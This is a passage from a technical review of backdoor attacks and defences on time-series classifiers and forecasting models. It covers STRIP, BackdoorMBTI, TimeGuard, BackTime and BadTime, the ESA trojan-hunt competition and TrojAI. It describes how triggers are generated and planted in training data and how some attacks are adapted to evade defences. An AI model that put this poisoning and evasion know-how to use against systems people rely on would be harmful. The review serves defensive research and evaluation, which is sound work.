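|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 2.40% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 3.55% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 7.10% | 5.35% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 9.85% | 8.05% | 9.25% |

At a 3% false-rejection rate, STRIP missed an average of 4.5% of the triggered audio recordings across the two networks. The paper's summary gives the average as 3.55%, but that is the result for the first network only. STRIP still clearly works against this trigger, and it takes little computation. Ten blends per recording were enough in practice and raised the processing time from 1.58 to 2.56 milliseconds.

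The trigger failed on about 1.6% of recordings in the first network, and excluding these lowers the share missed by 1.7 to 1.8 points. Nearly all of them therefore passed as clean, which does no harm because the network doesn't give them the attacker's label. A generated trigger that works on the original recording but not on the blends would also pass, but the attack would succeed.

The same paper includes an experiment on film reviews that is relevant to the many time-series datasets with two classes. When the defender mixed in words from reviews of either class, STRIP missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at a 3% false-rejection rate. This fell to 2.05% when the defender used only reviews from the class opposite to the network's prediction. The same change should help with heartbeat data.

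### BackdoorMBTI's tests on speech commands

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorMBTI*, compared several defences on images, text and sound. Their speech data consisted of 105,829 recordings of 35 spoken words, and the classifier was a network with four convolutional layers. They poisoned 10% of the training data with each of four attacks (Blend, DABA, GIS and UltraSonic). They class all four triggers as not sample-specific.

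For detection, they report accuracy, recall (the share of poisoned recordings flagged) and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged recordings that really are poisoned. Together, these three numbers determine how many clean recordings each method flagged:

| Attack | Activation clustering, poisoned flagged | Activation clustering, clean flagged | STRIP, poisoned flagged | STRIP, clean flagged |
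|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 31.8% | 32% | 37.8% | 36% |
| DABA | 32.0% | 32% | 46.8% | 49% |
| GIS | 31.8% | 32% | 43.5% | 43% |
| UltraSonic | 31.5% | 32% | 62.4% | 62% |

Both methods flagged clean recordings about as often as poisoned ones, so they did no better than picking at random. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe both as promising across different kinds of data.

These results probably reflect how the benchmark ran the methods more than the methods themselves. The benchmark's activation clustering also flagged 45% of clean images and 45% of images with a BadNets patch, whereas the method almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor in Qi and colleagues' tests. STRIP's results changed abruptly with the training data. After Yu and colleagues gave a quarter of the recordings random labels, STRIP caught 86% of UltraSonic recordings and flagged only about 4% of clean ones. Adding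 noise to a quarter of the recordings had nearly the same effect. A poor threshold could explain such jumps, and STRIP-ViTA's success on similar data shows the method can work on speech.

The results for repair and for training on poisoned data are more informative. Each table cell lists clean accuracy (CA), then attack success rate (ASR). Yu and colleagues excluded recordings from the target class when calculating ASR.

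| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.6% / 95.6% | 91.0% / 0.3% | 71.9% / 1.3% | 81.1% / 93.5% |
| DABA | 88.6% / 91.9% | 90.7% / 31.4% | 50.6% / 0.7% | 4.4% / 25.8% |
| GIS | 89.7% / 93.6% | 90.6% / 1.6% | 66.2% / 5.2% | 27.0% / 99.2% |
| UltraSonic | 87.7% / 92.0% | 89.3% / 0.3% | 39.4% / 58.4% | no result |

Plain fine-tuning did best and even raised CA slightly. Fine-Pruning stopped three of the four triggers but lowered accuracy by 18 to 48 points, much like its results in the heavier pruning tests on TSBA. Another method, which prunes channels by how strongly they amplify small changes, barely changed CA or ASR, so it presumably removed nothing.

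ABL failed on speech even though the triggers were fixed. Yu and colleagues found that it couldn't identify the recordings poisoned by UltraSonic at all, and with DABA it ruined the classifier. ABL had done much better against TSBA in the E2ABL tests, so a defender can't assume that settings that work on one kind of signal will work on another.

Even when the ASR is low, a network may still mislabel recordings that contain a trigger. After fine-tuning, the network gave the true label to 84.6% of the Blend recordings, but to only 16.9% of the GIS recordings and 7.7% of the DABA recordings. The GIS and DABA triggers alter the whole recording. With these triggers, the fine-tuned network gave the attacker's label rarely, or at least less often than before, but it still got most of the words wrong. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a command from working.

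The benchmark has no speech results for Neural Cleanse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the method's limits on input size. The *Defenses* page of BackdoorMBTI's documentation lists the method for images only.

### Generated triggers on movement sensors

Chathoth and Lee tested three defences against their trigger generator, which misleads classifiers that have no backdoor. For activation clustering, they used UCI HAR, a dataset of smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities. They split the clean and triggered test recordings that the classifier assigned to the target class into two groups. Triggered recordings appeared in both groups, so the method couldn't separate them from the clean ones.

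However, Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering to find poisoned examples in training data, and the training data here contained none. The result shows that the triggers give recordings much the same internal representation as real members of the target class, but not whether the method would find TSBA's triggers in a training set after the network had learned to respond to them.

Chathoth and Lee then pruned the same classifier with the setting 0.5, which in the software they used removes half of the weights. ASR stayed at 98%. CA fell from 94.3% to 92.9% when they pruned each layer separately, and to 93.9% when they pruned the network as a whole. The classifier had no backdoor, so the result shows only that pruning does little against triggers that exploit the clean task.

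The third test was more demanding because the attack was defence-aware. Chathoth and Lee retrained a gait classifier on triggered recordings with their correct labels, after which it classified 94.1% of such recordings correctly. They then trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, and it reached an ASR of 87%, compared with 91% originally. Retraining a classifier once on one generator's output therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can train another generator.

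Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026) describe a newer generator for movement data in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*. Their attacker uses a diffusion model, which creates data by removing noise step by step, and steers it with a text description. For example, the attacker might alter a recording of walking using the description "An old man is running". At a poison rate of 10%, the F1 score on clean data fell by 2 to 6 points on three datasets. On one of them, recordings of car assembly workers, ASR rose from 60% to 90% as the number of training examples per class grew from 5 to 20.

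Briston and colleagues tested no defences. Their method recreates the whole recording instead of adding a small change to it, so the trigger may have the same frequencies as ordinary movement. If so, a band-pass filter would remove little of it.

These studies of brain, heart, movement and speech signals tested only activation clustering, pruning and adversarial training against triggers generated by a neural network, and the classifier in those tests never had a backdoor. They tested filtering, STRIP, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, fine-tuning on clean data and ABL only against fixed triggers or Professor X's mixed spectra. Running the poisoned-data version of TSBA on the speech commands dataset would be a good way to fill the gap, because its 35 classes and more than 100,000 recordings would avoid the archives' tiny test sets and two-class problems.

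## Comparisons on forecasting models and in public detection programmes

The tests on classifiers each covered only a few defences. *TimeGuard*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests thirteen existing defences and a new one, but on models that forecast future values rather than classify series. One of the attacks it tests generates its triggers. The European Space Agency and TrojAI, a US government research programme, have also run public tests in which outside teams looked for backdoors.

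### How a backdoor works in a forecasting model

A forecasting model reads the last L_in values of each channel and predicts the next L_out. Developers train it on windows cut from one long recording. Each window usually starts one step after the previous one, so most values appear in many windows. Forecasting has no class labels, so the attacker chooses a target pattern that the forecast should follow, such as a false upward trend.

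Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, describe an attack of this kind for the poisoned-data setting:

1. Train a clean model and find the moments where its forecasts are least accurate. In a trial on traffic data, these moments were the easiest to attack.
2. Generate a trigger for each chosen moment with a graph neural network, which shares information between related channels. The generator uses only earlier values, because the attacker must have the trigger ready before live data reaches the model.
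3. In the channels under attack, overwrite the steps just before the moment with the trigger and the steps just after it with the target pattern.

The attacker replaces the values after v, the last unaltered value in the channel, with v + g (the trigger) followed by v + p (the target pattern). Limits on the size of g and p make both hard to notice, and the model learns p as the natural continuation of g. Because the target pattern is part of the series, a defender can look for it there, whereas the wrong answer in a classification attack is a separate label.

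*BadTime* reports that BackTime attacks forecasts of at most 12 steps, while its own method attacks forecasts of up to 720. *TimeGuard* tested BackTime on forecasts of up to 48 steps, where the attack became much weaker. BadTime requires more of the attacker, who must control the whole training process and every input channel.

### Thirteen defences against fixed and generated triggers

The main tests use three datasets: PEMS03 (traffic counts from 358 sensors), Weather (21 channels) and ETTm1 (seven channels from an electricity transformer). The three attacks poison 3% of the time steps and 30% of the channels. One inserts a fixed random trigger, and BackTime generates a new trigger each time. The third, FreqBack-TSF, adapts FreqBack to forecasting but replaces its sample-specific triggers with a single trigger optimised for all windows.

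The team measured two mean absolute errors. MAE_C is the forecast error on clean windows. MAE_P is the distance between the forecast on triggered windows and the attacker's target pattern, so a defender wants it to be high. A combined score, FDER, compares both with the values for the undefended model, marked here with a zero:

FDER = ½ · [1 + max(0, 1 − MAE_P⁰/MAE_P) − max(0, 1 − MAE_C⁰/MAE_C)]

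A defence that changes nothing has an FDER of 0.5, and one that doubles MAE_P without affecting clean forecasts has an FDER of 0.75. The table gives the average FDER over three networks on PEMS03.

| Defence | When it acts | Extra clean data | Fixed random trigger | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Before training | No | 0.502 | 0.475 | 0.539 |
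| TED | Before training | Yes | 0.528 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | Before training | Yes | 0.499 | 0.473 | 0.513 |
| ABL | During training | No | 0.493 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | During training | Yes | 0.454 | 0.475 | 0.532 |
| PDB | During training | Yes | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.639 |
| Fine-tuning | After training | Yes | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.594 |
| Fine-Pruning | After training | Yes | 0.633 | 0.647 | 0.623 |
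| Neural Attention Distillation | After training | Yes | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| IMS | After training | Yes | 0.466 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| TimeGuard | During training | No | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

TED and TED++ follow how a sample's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. ESTI separates samples by their loss, and IMS learns which parts of the network to prune. With PDB, the defender plants their own backdoor and adds its trigger to every input to override the attacker's. PDB came closest to TimeGuard, but the team had to assume the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger.

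The repairs did not consistently score lower against generated triggers than against fixed ones. Fine-Pruning scored slightly lower against BackTime than against the fixed random trigger on PEMS03 and ETTm1, but higher on Weather (0.762 versus 0.733). The filters applied before training did score lower against BackTime on Weather, reaching at most 0.54, compared with 0.62 to 0.64 against the fixed trigger.

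The team left out activation clustering because it works within classes, and forecasts have none. For spectral signatures, they used k-means to create 5, 10 or 20 artificial classes and reported the best result. They also tuned several other defences, so the older methods got a fairer test than the attack designers had given them.

The remaining three defences check inputs at prediction time. The team measured them by AUROC, the probability that a defence rates a triggered window as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. STRIP, adapted to measure how much forecasts vary across 100 blends, scored between 0.477 and 0.501 against BackTime. It took 278 seconds to process 200 PEMS03 windows, compared with 2.5 seconds for the model alone.

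IBD-PSC rescales parts of the network and flags inputs whose forecasts stay unusually stable. On Weather, its AUROC for the SimpleTM network was 0.047 with the fixed trigger and 0.245 with BackTime, both well below the chance level of 0.5. Forecasts for triggered windows were therefore usually less stable than those for clean ones, and reversing the rule would have detected many of them. But for another network, TimesNet, the values were 0.573 and 0.563, so a defender wouldn't know which rule to use.

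### How clean channels can hide a trigger

*TimeGuard* attributes the failure of the filters to dilution. If an attacker alters 30% of the channels and the defender gives each window a single score, the unaltered 70% can dominate that score. Trigger searches have a similar problem, because optimising over every channel spreads the reconstructed trigger across channels the attacker never touched.

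A simple model shows when averaging is harmful. Suppose that each channel's suspicion score has standard deviation σ, and that poisoning a channel raises its score by d. On its own, a poisoned channel stands out by d/σ. If the attacker poisons a share s of C channels, the average score rises by only s · d. When all channels rise and fall together, the average varies as much as a single channel, so the window stands out by

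s · d/σ

With s = 0.3, this is less than a third of the original signal. But if the channels vary independently, averaging also reduces the noise, to σ/√C, and the window stands out by

s · √C · d/σ

For 358 channels, this would be 5.7 times the signal in one channel. Dilution is therefore a problem when there are few channels or when they are strongly correlated, as neighbouring traffic sensors tend to be.

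The best evidence for the diagnosis is that TimeGuard's FDER on PEMS03 fell when its channel-by-channel treatment was removed, from 0.868 to 0.478 for the fixed trigger and from 0.808 to 0.507 for BackTime. Running the failed filters on data with every channel poisoned would test the diagnosis more directly, since there would be no clean channels to dilute the trigger. But the test with full poisoning covers only PDB and TimeGuard, which scored 0.690 and 0.748.

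### Why training loss stops being useful

ABL needs the losses of poisoned and clean examples to differ early in training. With the forecasting network FEDformer on the Weather dataset, the two losses became almost equal within a few epochs. The team suggests this happens because forecasting models fit continuous values, so there is no class label to make poisoned examples stand out in the loss, and because overlapping windows make poisoned and clean examples harder to tell apart.

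For example, suppose both the input and the forecast are 12 steps long and the attacker inserts a 4-step trigger followed by a 6-step pattern. Then 33 different windows contain at least one altered step, but only one has the complete trigger in its input and the complete pattern in its future. In some of the others, the trigger lies in the future, and the model has to predict it from ordinary data. These windows are hard to learn, so a method that looks for easy examples treats them as clean.

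ABL didn't fail everywhere. For SimpleTM on Weather, it scored 0.720 against the fixed trigger, though only 0.525 against BackTime.

### Channel-wise training

TimeGuard decides separately for each channel whether a window is safe to learn from. If m is 1 for a trusted combination of window t and channel c and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is the forecast error for that combination, the model minimises

Σ m_{t,c} · ℓ_{t,c} / Σ m_{t,c}

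A window can therefore still teach the model about its clean channels. The defender chooses the trusted windows in four steps:

1. Train a second network for ten epochs to predict earlier values from later ones. In each channel, keep the 20% of windows with the lowest error.
2. Measure how far each window lies from its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours in the same channel, using one minus their correlation as the distance. Steps near the boundary between past and future count most. Keep the 20% of windows with the largest average distance.
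3. Train the forecasting model for ten epochs on the windows that passed both checks.
4. Over another 90 epochs, raise the trusted share of each channel from 20% to 50%. Admit windows that lie far from their neighbours and, among those, prefer the ones with the lowest loss.

The second step assumes that poisoned windows resemble one another. The team supports this with a theorem about a simplified forecaster that averages the training outputs, giving more weight to inputs similar to the new one. For a triggered input x with target T(x), its forecast ŷ(x) satisfies

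‖ŷ(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ N_b · M · ε / (N_p · exp(−γσ_p²)) + L · σ_p

N_p and N_b are the numbers of poisoned and other training windows, and σ_p is the typical distance from x to the poisoned ones. M limits how far the other windows' outputs lie from the target, and L limits how quickly the target changes with the input. ε is the greatest similarity between x and any of the other windows, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A small σ_p makes the bound tighter, so closely clustered triggers help the attack. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a successful attack needs such a cluster.

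The first two steps contribute less than the rest. Removing both lowered FDER on PEMS03 only to 0.852 for the fixed trigger and 0.799 for BackTime, while selecting windows by loss alone in the fourth step lowered it to 0.607 and 0.586.

TimeGuard's results were weaker on ETTm1. It scored 0.652 against BackTime, almost the same as PDB's 0.648, and raised the clean error by 14%. With FEDformer, it scored 0.582, while Neural Attention Distillation reached 0.694. TimeGuard still has the advantage of needing no clean data.

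A high MAE_P also does not always mean a good repair. Against BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard's MAE_P was between 32 and 41 on all eight networks tested, which may be roughly the distance between an ordinary forecast and the target. With the fixed trigger, it ranged from 40 to 221, although the target pattern had the same shape. A model that ignored the trigger should be about equally far from the target in both cases, so the highest values suggest that the fixed trigger still distorted the forecast, but not towards the attacker's pattern.

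TimeGuard's reported lead over PDB against BadTime seems to rest on a copying error. *TimeGuard* reports an average FDER of 0.847 for its own defence and 0.715 for PDB. But the defence's scores for the three networks (0.867, 0.918 and 0.756) are identical to those for FreqBack-TSF. Recalculating them from the errors reported for BadTime gives an average of about 0.73, so the two defences performed almost equally.

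The team also ran a defence-aware test with generated triggers, changing BackTime so that its poisoned windows resembled one another less and looked normal to the backwards-predicting network. TimeGuard's FDER fell from 0.808 to 0.744. The attack also became slightly weaker, with its undefended MAE_P rising from 14.2 to 15.3. This is stronger evidence than a test with an unmodified attack, although the defence's designers built the modified attack themselves.

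### Which findings apply to classifiers

Dilution can also affect a classifier with several channels, mainly when the defender examines the raw signals or searches for a trigger across all of them. Defences that use the network's last hidden layer should be less affected, because a classifier makes one decision for the whole series, and even a trigger in one channel has to change the internal representation enough to alter that decision. A forecasting model has a separate output for each channel, so an attack on a few channels can leave the rest of its representation unchanged. TSBA also changes every channel, so dilution is unlikely to explain its results.

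The problem with training loss applies less directly to classification. Each series in the classification archives has its own label and doesn't overlap with others, and both ABL and E2ABL greatly weakened TSBA on these archives. The problem could return in classifiers for movement or brain signals if developers cut long recordings into overlapping windows, because some windows would then contain only part of a trigger.

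TimeGuard would need a redesign to work on classifiers. A classifier has one label per series, so the defender can't trust that label for one channel and reject it for another. The first step would also require a network to reconstruct a heartbeat from the label "normal", which it can't do. The defender could still compute neighbour distances, but TSBA's changes are so small that they would barely affect the correlations between series.

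### The space-operations competition

In the summer of 2025, the European Space Agency ran a competition to reconstruct triggers hidden in models that forecast spacecraft measurements. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 217 teams took part. Earlier competitions had covered image classifiers, language models and other systems, but not time series. According to the original description, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), the most similar earlier competition asked entrants to find where the trigger was in an image, not what it looked like.

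The organisers supplied clean data, one clean model and 45 test models. They had made 44 of these by training the clean model further on poisoned data, each with a different static trigger. The last was a control without a backdoor. Each trigger had 75 time steps in three channels, and the poisoned model copied it into the forecast:

f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T

Here X is the ordinary input, T is the trigger and f is the poisoned model. Participants knew the trigger's length and that the model would copy the trigger, but not the trigger's shape or when the copy would appear.

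The score is the average error over the trigger's 225 values, divided by the trigger's range. If a trigger runs from −0.05 to 0.05 and every reconstructed value is off by 0.005, the score is 0.05. A lower score is better, and the scaled error for each value is capped at 1.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| First place (AmbrosM) | 0.044 |
| Second place (ESA Sports) | 0.051 |
| Third place (Shotte) | 0.057 |
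| Organisers' method, based on Neural Cleanse | 0.150 |
| Zero for every value | 0.173 |

Half of the teams did better than submitting only zeros. The winner started from 35 simple shapes, adjusted the best ones and refined them by gradient descent. A further step used the copying behaviour directly. It replaced a candidate trigger δ with the change that δ caused in the forecast,

δ ← f(X + δ) − f(X)

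and repeated this until δ stopped changing. The true trigger stays the same under this step because the model reproduces it. A classifier outputs only class probabilities, which don't have the shape of a trigger, so the step has no equivalent there.

Kotowski and colleagues describe the winning search as using the clean data and the poisoned model, but not the clean model. The clean model may therefore have mattered less than the fixed trigger and its visible copy. None of the seven leading teams whose methods the organisers describe relied on comparing the models' weights, although the organisers had expected some teams to try it.

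The first- and third-placed teams closely reproduced even a random, rapidly switching trigger, but the second-placed team's smoothing filter spoiled its attempt. All three teams slightly misplaced a short wave packet, partly because the poisoned model also responded to shifted copies of it. An imprecise reconstruction can therefore still activate a backdoor.

The competition had two controls that the TSBA and FreqBack defence tests lacked. The organisers confirmed that the clean model didn't react significantly to any of the triggers, which rules out patterns that would mislead an unmodified model. They also included the model without a backdoor to catch false alarms, though one such model gives little evidence of how often a method would raise them.

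Because the organisers and participants were separate, the people tuning the methods also couldn't see the answers. During the competition, teams saw scores for only 15 triggers, and the other 30 decided the ranking. The results still provide little evidence about generated triggers, since a single reconstruction can't describe a pattern that changes with each input. Kotowski and colleagues recommend using BackTime or BadTime in future rounds.

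### TrojAI and trigger inversion

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. Statistical analysis of model weights was much faster but worked best on small models for which the defender had reference models.

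TrojAI's teams also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model acquires without an attacker. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An inversion method can wrongly flag such a shortcut as a planted trigger, as Neural Cleanse did on image models.

None of the programme's 27 tasks used time series, according to Kotowski and colleagues. The tasks covered images, language, malware detection and reinforcement learning, among other areas. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one area often failed in another and took significant work to adapt. The success of trigger inversion therefore doesn't show that it would work on heartbeats. Reese and colleagues also describe completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model as an unsolved problem.

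TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations often receive a model without its training data. This matches TSBA's supplied-model setting. The programme did not cover methods for finding poisoned training data, so its results can't help a victim in the poisoned-data setting choose between filtering the data and using a defence such as E2ABL.
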